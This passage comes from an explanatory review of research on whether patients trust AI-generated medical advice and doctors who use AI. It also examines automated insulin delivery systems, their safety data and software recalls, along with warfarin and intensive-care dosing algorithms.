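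Patients with a stigmatised disease might prefer to tell a machine about it rather than a person. To test this, Guo and Chen gave half the students a consultation about AIDS to read and the other half one about heart disease. Stigma did not increase their preference for the AI. This is a weak test, because the students, whose average age was under 19, were reading someone else's conversation and not disclosing anything about themselves.

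### When readers don't know who wrote the advice

The clearest evidence of over-trust comes from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online service where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early large language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as "high accuracy" and 44% as "low accuracy".

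About 100 people then tried to tell which answers came from a doctor. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, no better than chance. Their confidence averaged almost 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

Another group of about 100 rated the answers without knowing the source.

| Answer | Share who considered it valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Tendency to follow the advice (1–5) |
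| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-accuracy AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The differences in following the advice were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between low-accuracy AI and doctors. People trusted the less accurate AI only 0.2 points less than the more accurate one on a five-point scale, which should worry clinics.

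However, some of the "low accuracy" answers were merely doubtful, since three physicians answering "maybe" and one answering "yes" was enough to put an answer in that category. The doctors' answers were also a weak standard of comparison, as many were hasty and garbled. Other physicians who graded all the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors and the AI. The public therefore had some reason to rate the two about equally, but it failed to distinguish the AI's better answers from its worse ones.

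GPT-3 is very old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they also write better, which may make the remaining mistakes harder for patients to spot.

### How both findings can be true

Experiments that show distrust of AI usually keep the advice the same and change the label, while those that show a preference for AI usually hide the label and change the text. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) changed both. Its 142 participants read answers to health questions written by either professionals or GPT-4. Each participant saw some answers labelled as human and others as AI, regardless of who had written them. Participants trusted GPT-4's text more than the professionals' text, but they also trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI, whoever had written it. The type of question (treatment, symptoms or general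 health) made no significant difference, and a laboratory study with 40 people supported the same conclusions.

A simple sum describes the pattern:

trust = starting level + T (if an AI wrote the text) − L (if the label names an AI)

T is the trust that advice gains when an AI writes it, and L is the trust it loses when it is labelled as AI-written. Reis and colleagues measured L, because they gave everyone the same advice under different labels. Shekar and colleagues measured T in the group that rated answers without a label. When labels are honest, the difference between a patient's trust in AI advice and her trust in human advice is T − L, which can be positive or negative. If nobody tells her that an AI wrote the advice, the difference is T.

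In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues labeled the answers "doctor", "AI" or "doctor assisted by AI", and the labels had little effect overall. The "doctor" label made people trust the AI's high-accuracy answers more but did not raise trust in its low-accuracy ones. The experiment divided only 100 people among the three labels, so this result may not replicate.

The effect of labelling advice as AI can also be small compared with other influences. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 US adults that advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the advice more credible when they were told it came from the human, but whether it matched common sense mattered about as much, and sometimes more. In one scenario, a patient with chest discomfort was told either to go to the emergency room or, because a heart attack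 was unlikely in his case, to treat it as acid reflux. Both were meant to be sound advice, but people found the more surprising acid reflux advice less credible. Surprising advice lost more credibility here than in a low-risk scenario about diet.

The experiment probably overstates how much labels matter in everyday use, because real patients often don't read such labels, and Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't correctly say who had given the advice.

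### Trust as a sign of quality

Patients may trust prescribing software for reasons unrelated to the quality of its prescriptions. Suppose 85% of a clinic's patients trust its software. They could trust it because it chooses drugs well, but also because it writes clearly, tells them what they already believed, or was never recognized as software. If the clinic adds a prominent AI label and trust falls to 70%, the prescriptions have not become any worse. To learn whether they are good, the clinic has to check them against patients' results or expert judgement. If it adjusts the software to win higher ratings, the advice may become more agreeable without becoming safer.

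High trust in an AI can be a sign of distrust in doctors. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. Such patients may be the least inclined to check the AI's advice with a doctor.

The negative effect of an AI label is the result that has held up best since 2025. Sun and colleagues found it again with different materials, and so did Landrum and colleagues, who had preregistered the prediction. Using GPT-4, Sun and colleagues also found the same preference for AI-written text that Shekar and colleagues had found with GPT-3. They did not replicate the over-trust in poor advice, because they screened GPT-4's answers against the professionals' before showing them to anyone. None of these newer experiments retested uniqueness neglect, which still rests mostly on the 2019 work and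 the partial support from 2021.

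## Does a doctor lose patients' trust by using AI?

Patients usually hear about an AI-assisted treatment choice from a doctor, and they may judge the doctor for using AI, whatever they think of the AI itself. In experiments on treatment advice, Guo and Chen found a penalty for combining a physician with AI, but Soellner and Koenigstorfer did not. Newer work suggests that the effect depends largely on what the doctor uses the AI for and whether the doctor has visibly made a judgement first.

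### Doctors who advertise their AI

For *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a fictional family doctor, like one they might see on a billboard or social media. The study, run in January 2025, randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group's advertisement did not mention AI, and the other three stated that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis and treatment, respectively. Participants then rated the doctor on scales from 1 to 5.

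| Average rating (1–5) | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to book an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every rating with AI is significantly lower than the rating without it. A common way to judge the size of such a gap is Cohen's d, which compares it with how much people's answers vary anyway:

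d = (average without AI − average with AI) / standard deviation of the answers

For AI in treatment, d is 0.30 for competence and 0.41 for willingness to book, both between the usual benchmarks for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group that read nothing about AI will be more willing to book than one from the group that read about AI in treatment about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Few patients would leave a practice over this, but a practice that competes for new patients might notice it.

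The three kinds of AI use did not differ significantly. Treatment has the lowest average in every row, which is consistent with people minding it most, but the experiment can't confirm that. It is odd that people rated a doctor as less competent for using AI to do paperwork. Perhaps they dislike the word "AI", or have doubts about a doctor who advertises using it. An advertisement that mentioned some other technology would have helped to separate these explanations.

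In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a starker contrast with 1,030 US adults. The advertisements stated either that the practice used AI tools for diagnostics and therapy or that it never did. People rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were also less willing to book, to travel or wait for an appointment, and to follow the doctor's treatment plan, and they were more inclined to seek a second opinion. The gap in willingness to book was a little over half a standard deviation.

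Part of that gap probably comes from the comparison. Some patients prefer a doctor who never uses AI, so the gap combines what one doctor loses by saying they use it with what another gains by saying they never do. The loss was larger among people under 45, but Reis, Choi and colleagues had not planned that analysis and treat it with caution.

### Whether the doctor judges first

An advertisement gives people little information, so a single sentence about AI can strongly affect their judgment. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) asked people in Germany to judge whole consultations. Participants imagined four visits to an eye doctor, including a glaucoma check-up and an emergency with a detached retina. In each visit, the doctor examined images of the eye, explained what was wrong and recommended what to do.

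The first experiment, with 489 people, compared a doctor who used no AI, one whose AI marked up features in the images, and one whose AI also suggested a diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, trust in the decision averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with marked-up images and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. People also thought the doctor who received a suggested diagnosis was more likely to overlook their individual circumstances, so concern about uniqueness neglect can extend to human doctors.

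When asked what would increase their trust, several participants said the doctor should reach a diagnosis before looking at the AI's. Schaffernak and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 570 people.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision (1–7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Looked at the images and the AI's markings together | 5.51 | 5.89 |
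| Judged the images first, then saw the AI's markings | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Looked at the images and the AI's diagnosis together | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Judged the images first, then saw the AI's diagnosis | 5.35 | 5.67 |

People trusted the doctor who saw the AI's diagnosis before making a judgment significantly less than any of the other doctors. When the doctor judged first, trust was not significantly lower with a suggested diagnosis than with marked-up images. People trusted the decision more when the AI only marked up the images than when there was no AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI generally reduces trust.

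The participants' comments suggest why the order matters. Many feared that a tired or hurried doctor would simply pass on the AI's answer. A doctor who commits to a diagnosis first seems to provide two opinions, while one who starts from the AI's answer may provide only one. (Whether doctors who judge first are in fact more accurate is a separate question.)

Willingness to follow the advice changed less. In the first experiment, the three doctors did not differ significantly. In the second, people were less willing to follow the doctor who saw the AI's diagnosis straight away than a doctor who used marked-up images, but no doctor who used AI scored significantly lower than the doctor who did not. One likely reason is that every consultation ended with a worrying result and advice to act on it, which people may follow to be on the safe side even if they dislike how the doctor reached it.

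The participants were mostly women and averaged about 25 years old, which is young for glaucoma. The AI also never proposed a treatment. If the same pattern holds for drugs, the bus driver's doctor would do better to choose a drug before looking at the software's suggestion, and to tell her that the choice came first.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

A doctor's advice to wait tests patients' trust more, particularly if the AI recommends acting now. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a lung cancer screening scan had found a small nodule. In one reading, the nodule measured 7 mm, the risk of cancer was 1–2%, and the recommendation was a repeat scan in six months. In the other, it measured 9 mm, the risk was 5–15%, and the recommendation was a further scan immediately.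 Participants read the results and chose which scan they wanted.

| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Share choosing the immediate scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait six months | No AI | 4.57 | 37% |
| Wait six months | Wait six months | 4.55 | 37% |
| Wait six months | Scan now | 4.01 | 52% |
| Scan now | Wait six months | 4.63 | 64% |

In the first three groups the radiologist gave the same advice. Participants agreed with the radiologist no more when the AI supported the advice. When the AI opposed it, agreement fell by half a point, and fewer than half of the participants followed the advice. The radiologist's overall rating was 6.82 out of 10 when the AI recommended more testing, compared with 7.45 when no AI was used.

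The radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI lost no trust on average, but reactions differed. Compared with people with middling preferences, those who generally want everything possible done agreed more strongly with this radiologist, and those who prefer to do only what is necessary agreed less.

Madanay and colleagues suggest that patients may trust an AI over a clinician when the AI detects more, but the choices of scan in their study suggest that people lean towards the more cautious opinion and give more weight to the radiologist's. The share choosing an immediate scan rose by 15 percentage points when only the AI recommended one, and by 27 when only the radiologist did. A patient who learns that a second reader puts her risk of cancer at 5–15% has some reason to want the scan even if she still trusts the first, especially since the researchers didn't tell participants how accurate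 either reader was.

Doctors still have a worrying incentive. A radiologist who thinks the AI is overcautious can avoid losing patients' confidence by ordering the scan anyway, which leads to unnecessary tests and biopsies. The same might be true of treatment, though this experiment didn't test it. If the software recommends amlodipine today and the doctor thinks the bus driver could safely try losing weight for six months first, the doctor would have more to explain by advising the wait than by prescribing the drug.

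A smaller experiment, described in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), did involve a treatment. In it, 135 US adults had an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed. Agreement made the recommendation more credible, unlike in the lung scan experiment. Disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty and think the doctor lazier. Both effects appeared only when Dr. Alex came across as human-like.

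The researchers recommend that doctors explain why an AI might be wrong about a particular patient, for instance because its data came mostly from white Western people. That seems sensible, though Tutella reports no test of it. Some patients will want more than an explanation. In the focus group study *Children and adolescents‘ views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, the young people wanted a third opinion or further tests if a doctor and an AI disagreed.

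The researchers also suggest that the doctor say "one of the tools" has highlighted a few points worth exploring. This wording might well protect trust, but partly by not telling the patient that the tool is an AI.

### Telling patients or keeping quiet

Many doctors may already be using AI without telling their patients. In June 2026, only 16% of US adults said that a healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure, according to Kikuchi. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) contrasts this with an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI in their practices. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a doctor who uses AI may not use it for every patient, and the 81% includes 9% who weren't sure which of the listed uses their practice had adopted. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In *Sociotechnical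 influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, an interview study, three ophthalmologists who had used such systems in practice said that their patients remained unaware of it.

The advertisement experiments give doctors a reason not to disclose that they use AI, but the best evidence on the risk of hiding it comes from outside medicine. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports a long series of experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not the other person already knew about the AI. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. However, people lost even more trust if a third party exposed their AI use.

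On trust alone, the choice comes down to a simple comparison. Let D be the trust a doctor loses by telling a patient, E the trust lost if the patient finds out some other way, and p the chance that she finds out. Silence costs less trust if

p × E < D

If doctors lose twice as much trust when patients discover their AI use as when they disclose it, staying silent loses less trust overall unless more than half of patients find out. The loss from disclosure seems to be modest for doctors. None of the experiments with doctors measured the loss from being found out, and the share of patients who find out is unknown, although it presumably rises as more people come to expect AI in their care. Patients may also lose some trust merely because they suspect AI use. *Generative AI as Third Agent* cites a study outside healthcare in which people judged a conversation partner as less cooperative if they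 thought the partner was using AI-generated replies.

The comparison also leaves out the best reason to tell patients, which is that trust preserved by silence depends on the patient's ignorance. If she would have objected to the AI, silence has taken that choice from her, and the doctor's good standing with her is no evidence that she accepts it. This would be so even if p were zero. (What the law obliges doctors to disclose is a different matter.)

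Doctors may be able to reduce the trust they lose by disclosing AI use if they choose what they say. In Schilke and Reimann's work, trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. But a human who reviews an AI's output gives their judgement after the AI. The eye doctors in the German experiment recovered trust by making their own judgement before they looked at the AI's diagnosis. A doctor who does this can tell patients so, which should be more reassuring.

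### What patients want to be told

Most Americans want to be told when AI is used in their care. In the Pew survey that Kikuchi reports, 81% said that a provider should tell them if AI is used to make a diagnosis, 72% if it takes notes during an appointment, 64% if it orders prescription refills, and 56% if it schedules an appointment. The list did not include choosing a drug, which is presumably closer to diagnosis than to ordering refills. Many people also want more say over whether AI is used in their care (63%), and 53% think they have little or none.

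*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports on online focus groups with 42 US patients. Most wanted to hear more than just that AI was being used. They asked who made the tool, what it was for, how well it had performed and whether it had been tested on people like them. About two-thirds considered it important to be told about every use of AI in their care, and 74% considered it important that the provider explain how they reached a decision based on the AI's result. The patients also tended to have a favourable view of physicians who used AI, which is some evidence that people react differently when they can discuss its use than when they see it briefly in an advertisement.

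Focus group participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to hear about the AI before anyone used it, so that they had time to think.

Others don't want to be told. One man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said of his doctor's AI, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," and compared it to a plumber's tool. Another patient in that study wanted to know, because the doctor's opinion would then be partly the AI's. The two patients disagree about what the AI does. Software that recommends a drug can sway the doctor, whereas a wrench doesn't influence which pipe a plumber replaces. The plumber comparison therefore fits an AI that sharpens an image better than one that chooses a treatment.

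Doctors are also divided. Those interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* thought openness was essential to patients' trust, but expected to decide for themselves when and how to tell patients about the AI.

### Evidence from real consultations

All the experiments on doctors who use AI relied on imaginary doctors. The nearest evidence from real consultations concerns patients who use AI themselves. For *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave some patients a chatbot to use before they saw their physician, who did not know about the experiment. Patients and physicians disagreed about whether communication had improved, but both reported that the patients with the chatbot were less inclined to follow medical advice. The chatbot may have helped patients understand their condition while making them less likely to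 treat the doctor's opinion as final.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports less troubling results from people who had consulted an AI about their own health. Those who thought the AI had agreed with their physician tended to trust the physician more. Disagreements were uncommon and rarely led people to side with the AI; most asked the physician to explain or went to another one. But people who already trust their doctor may be more likely to see agreement, so it is unclear whether the agreement increased their trust. The chatbot experiment is therefore better evidence of how AI affects adherence. Neither study can show how patients would react to a doctor who used AI during a consultation.

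## What happens when a computer already sets the dose?

Many people with type 1 diabetes already let software adjust their dose of insulin, a dangerous drug, while they sleep. In England and Wales, 73% of children with the disease now use such a system, according to Diabetes Times' *World-first NHS artificial pancreas rollout helps children with diabetes*. This use is better evidence of acceptance than people's answers about a hypothetical clinic, though it involves only one drug and an unusually demanding disease.

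Type 1 diabetes stops the body from making insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose (sugar) from the blood. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, and a severe shortage can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can make a person lose consciousness. People who manage the disease by hand have to choose doses that avoid both dangers several times a day, for life.

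### How the loop works

A closed-loop system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump, and an algorithm that connects them (German Center for Diabetes Research, *Type 1 Diabetes*, 2025). The sensor takes a reading every few minutes. The algorithm forecasts glucose from recent readings and the insulin still active in the body. Suppose glucose is at 130 mg/dL and falling by 2 every minute. At that rate it would reach 70, the bottom of the usual target range of 70 to 180, in half an hour, so the algorithm reduces or stops the background flow of insulin. If the predicted glucose is too high, the algorithm increases the flow, and some systems also give a correction dose. The cycle repeats with each reading, so a poor forecast needn't do much harm.

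Preset limits cap the dose the algorithm can give, and if the sensor stops sending data, the pump goes back to a preset rate. However, *Closed-loop therapy* notes that sensor readings lag behind changes in glucose, and that systems may handle exercise poorly unless the user turns on a setting for it.

Most current systems are "hybrid", meaning the patient still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal and confirm a dose for it. The clinician usually chooses the main settings with the patient and reviews the data at appointments, which may be months apart. Between appointments, the patient can adjust many of those settings or switch the automation off. In Baum and Laux's terms, the patient is a gate for mealtime doses and a switch for the automatic ones, while the clinician is neither.

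These algorithms are also fairly conventional software. In *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, Shao, Scheideman and colleagues (2026) expect AI to manage many of them soon, which implies that it doesn't yet.

### Working out a meal dose

The calculator in Omnipod 5, a widely used system, takes in the carbohydrate the user enters, the current glucose level and its rate of change, the insulin still active from earlier doses, and three adjustable settings, according to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*. Leaving out the rate of change, a simplified version is

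dose = carbohydrate / R + (glucose − target) / F − active insulin

where R is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and F is how far one unit lowers glucose. The following numbers are illustrative and no guide to anyone's dose. A girl is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, and one unit covers 10 g. Her glucose is 200 against a target of 120, one unit lowers it by 40, and 1.5 units are still active from her last dose.

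60 / 10 + (200 − 120) / 40 − 1.5 = 6 + 2 − 1.5 = 6.5 units

Now suppose that someone has set R to 5 by mistake.

60 / 5 + (200 − 120) / 40 − 1.5 = 12 + 2 − 1.5 = 12.5 units

At 40 mg/dL per unit, the six extra units could lower her glucose by 240 mg/dL more than intended, which is more than the 200 she started with. As her glucose falls, the algorithm will stop the background insulin, but it can't remove what the pump has already delivered. If her background rate is one unit an hour, three hours without it would offset only half of the error, so she will need sugar quickly.

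The calculator did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a wrong setting. To catch the mistake, the girl or her parents would have to know that a meal like this usually takes six or seven units, and check the screen before confirming. If they don't, the same setting will make the dose too high at the next meal too.

Much of the remaining danger seems to come from overdoses that users give themselves. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* covers more than 8,600 users of one hybrid system. Over more than 500,000 days of automated dosing, users or clinics reported 11 severe episodes of low glucose, seven of which appeared to follow manual overdosing. Some of those users may have taken extra insulin because they didn't trust the algorithm to bring down a high reading, but a count of events can't confirm that.

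### Glucose control and dangerous events

Automated systems clearly keep glucose in the target range for longer. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 46 randomised trials with 4,113 participants. Compared with an ordinary insulin pump, hybrid systems increased time in range by 19.7 percentage points, and more advanced hybrids by 24.1 points, or almost six hours a day. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, because 31 of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, companies helped fund most of them, and the pattern of results suggests some less favourable trials went unpublished.

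The pooled evidence on low glucose was much less certain, but one trial, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, found a benefit. Among people whose glucose was already fairly well controlled, those using the automated system spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL than those taking daily injections, a difference of over an hour a day.

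Trials are usually too small to count the events that patients fear most, so a large registry study is useful. Beate Karges and colleagues examined the records of 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg. All had a pump and a sensor, but only about half had an algorithm that adjusted the insulin. The German Center for Diabetes Research reports the results, including HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months.

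| Outcome | Hybrid closed loop | Pump adjusted by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time in target range | 64% | 52% |
| HbA1c | 7.34% | 7.50% |
| Comas from low glucose, per 100 patient-years | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis, per 100 patient-years | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Ketoacidosis among people with HbA1c of 8.5% or more, per 100 patient-years | 5.25 | 1.53 |

If automation caused these differences, a thousand young people using it for a year would have about three fewer comas and eight more episodes of ketoacidosis. The overall rate of severe low glucose did not differ significantly. Because the systems weren't randomly assigned, doctors may have given them more often to patients already at risk of ketoacidosis. But *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a review of randomised trials, found that seven of the eight reported cases of ketoacidosis were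 in the automated groups.

Both groups in the registry study used pumps, so the pump alone can't explain the gap. Perhaps people watch their glucose less closely once an algorithm does it for them, and react later when insulin stops reaching the body. The 8,600 users with personal targets had 13 episodes of ketoacidosis. The automation wasn't running during six of them, and four involved a failure of the tubing or needle that carries the insulin. An algorithm can't make up for a blocked tube by ordering more insulin. Karges and colleagues recommend that patients check closely for ketones, the acids behind ketoacidosis, when their glucose control seems to be worsening.

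Automated dosing also works in type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that it raised time in range by 22 percentage points compared with conventional insulin treatment. A few trials have removed the mealtime step. In one, described in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, 26 adults on dialysis spent 52.8% of the time in range with a fully automated system, compared with 37.7% with their usual treatment. The only severe episode of low blood sugar during the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running.

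### Who uses these systems, and who stops

Use of the systems can rise quickly once a health service pays for them. After NICE, England's guideline body, recommended hybrid systems in December 2023, the share of children with type 1 diabetes using one rose from 36% to 62% in a year, according to its *Artificial pancreas transforming lives of thousands of children and young people*. Diabetes Times reports that the share is only 18% among people of all ages with the condition in England, but the rollout concentrated on children for its first two years, so the low figure is weak evidence about whether adults want the device.

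A better measure is the share of people who accept a system when a clinic offers them one. Diabetes Times' *National Pregnancy in Diabetes Audit 2025 published* (2026) summarises an audit of pregnant women with diabetes in England and Wales, in which 76.8% accepted, with no differences between ethnic or socioeconomic groups. Other patients might accept less often, because pregnant women have a strong reason to want tight control of their glucose. Even so, these women were making a real decision about their treatment, and almost a quarter declined.

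In the US, money keeps some people from using an insulin pump. *Trends and Disparities in Technology Use and Glycemic Control* found that 47% of young people with type 1 diabetes used both a pump and a sensor in 2021–2023, and that gaps in pump use by race and insurance had widened. *Increasing Insulin Pump Use in Youth with Type 1 Diabetes* lists barriers including cost, insurance coverage, physical discomfort, worries about safety, and bias among prescribers. A child may lack a pump because the parents distrust the algorithm, or because they want a pump and can't get one.

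Most people who start using an automated insulin delivery system keep it, at least for a year. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* followed roughly 100 people who started on Omnipod 5, and nine stopped within 12 months. Three preferred not to use it, and two stopped over safety concerns about their own errors. The other four stopped because of connection problems, pregnancy, a skin reaction and a move abroad. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, four of 80 children went back to injections within six months, mainly because they found the device hard to accept. *Pilot Study of Early Adoption of Automated Insulin Delivery in Underresourced Youth* (Yen, Belapurkar and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 19 publicly insured American children soon after diagnosis. Six months after the study ended, 85% were still using the system, but with so few children,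 one or two families could have changed that figure a lot.

People stay even though the systems annoy them. Of the adults in an English pilot who answered the question, 94.5% said that the system had improved their quality of life, according to *Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes in England*. Yet when Griffin, Hagan and colleagues (2026), in *The results of ProHCL*, surveyed users from the same programme, 54.4% reported a greater burden from alarms and 21.6% had more information than they could handle. These adults had begun with poor glucose control. Their time in range rose from 33.7% to 60.4%, which may well be worth some beeping. (The pilot had no control group, and people who start with unusually bad results tend to improve somewhat anyway.)

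Some users also hand over more of the work over time. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* followed young users of a hybrid system for 48 months. Their mealtime doses fell from 5.5 to 3.7 a day, and the share of their insulin taken with meals fell from 58% to 34%, with the algorithm supplying more of the rest. This may reflect growing trust, or the teenagers may just have tired of counting carbohydrates. A patient can also keep using an algorithm they dislike because the alternative is worse. Shao and colleagues attribute the spread of these systems mainly to better glucose control and the accumulating evidence, and warn against reading it as a direct sign of rising trust.

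### Faults in the dosing software

Users have had to put up with software faults. In 2023 the maker of Omnipod 5 recalled its Android app because it ignored a decimal point typed as the first character. A user who entered ".2" units of insulin could get 2, and one who entered ".20" could get 20. The FDA counted 28,919 affected devices in the US, two injuries and no deaths. The company advised users to check the dose on the screen, because the system always delivers the amount shown. According to another FDA record, the iPhone version could enter a digit twice if the user typed it while holding down the entry field to magnify it, so a dose of 5 units could become 55. The same error in the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio would make the calculated dose far too small.

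Other defects affected how the software used sensor readings. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a Tandem Diabetes Care pump that could give too much or too little insulin because it misjudged glucose trends after a gap in the sensor data if glucose was above 255 at either end of the gap. That recall covered only 63 units, but one in August 2025 covered 122,958 Tandem pumps that could give unexpected automatic correction doses, according to RegDataLab (2025). The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) reports that a delayed sensor reading could leave users of the iLet, another company's pump, with only background and mealtime insulin and no automatic corrections.

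The largest number of reported injuries comes from pumps that stopped when they should have kept delivering insulin. The Tandem Mobi could sound an alarm for a blockage that did not exist and suspend insulin until the user responded. By 28 October 2026 the company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). Stopping insulin is the safe response when glucose is falling, but here it caused the harm. More than half of the users Griffin and colleagues surveyed already felt burdened by alarms, and someone who has slept through harmless alarms may also sleep through this one.

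Injury counts show that one defect can reach tens of thousands of patients at once, but they don't measure how risky each pump is, because they depend on how many people use it and how diligently they report problems. In the February 2025 recall, Tandem told users to switch off the automation and carry on with their programmed insulin rates, which works only because these patients can still run the pump themselves.

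### Insulin between visits, warfarin and intensive care

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject long-acting insulin once a day. The dose needs repeated adjustment, and *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* notes that most patients get too little adjustment, partly because they fear low glucose. It describes a randomised trial by Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford (2023), in which a voice assistant adjusted the dose for adults at home without needing a clinician to approve each change. The trial compared the assistant with standard care and had only 32 participants. Those with the assistant reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, while most of the others hadn't reached one after eight weeks. The assistant group also took their insulin more reliably, on 83% of occasions compared with 50%. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the quality of the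 doses and how much from a daily conversation about them.

For decades, software has proposed doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so clinics adjust the dose using a blood test. In 2008 Leon Poller and colleagues reported a trial with more than 13,000 patients that compared computer-assisted dosing with dosing by experienced clinic staff. Computer-assisted dosing kept test results in the target range more of the time, but the overall reduction in bleeding and clotting was not statistically significant. A 2017 trial led by Brian Gage, with 1,650 patients who were having a hip or knee replaced, found fewer complications when the dosing algorithm also used the patient's genes (10.8% against 14.7%). Both groups had doses from an algorithm, so the trial tested the benefit of adding genetic information, not of using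 a computer. In both trials, the software made recommendations to medical staff, who remained responsible for the prescription, so patients who followed the advice may have been trusting the clinic more than the program.

The evidence for the learned policies in intensive care is much weaker. In 2025, Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure, in patients with septic shock. When they checked the rule against the records of more than 10,000 patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower where doctors had started the drug at about the time the rule would have. But the doctors had made those decisions without seeing the rule, and may have acted differently with patients who were more likely to survive anyway. The insulin policy for patients recovering from heart surgery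 also came from past records.

*Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* reports a small randomised trial of closed-loop insulin delivery in surgical patients in China who were outside intensive care. Their blood glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with automated dosing and 61.2% with a conventional pump and a sensor. Neither group had severe low blood glucose, but the trial was too small to detect a difference in rare events. In intensive care, many patients are sedated and can't accept or refuse automated dosing.

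### Why other patients may react differently

A person with type 1 diabetes can see within a few hours whether the algorithm's doses are working. After a month, they have watched it handle perhaps a hundred meals and can base their trust on that. The bus driver from the first section would have to wait weeks to see the full effect of a blood pressure tablet, and she would never know whether it had prevented a stroke. She would have to base her trust in the software on someone else's statistics or on how well it writes.

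Insulin dosing also has one main target that a sensor can measure and most patients agree on. Patients disagree far more about whether to have prostate surgery or which side effects they would tolerate, and no sensor can measure which choice suits them. Mistakes are easier to limit with insulin too, because an algorithm that delivers small doses every few minutes can stop when glucose falls, whereas removing a prostate can't be undone.

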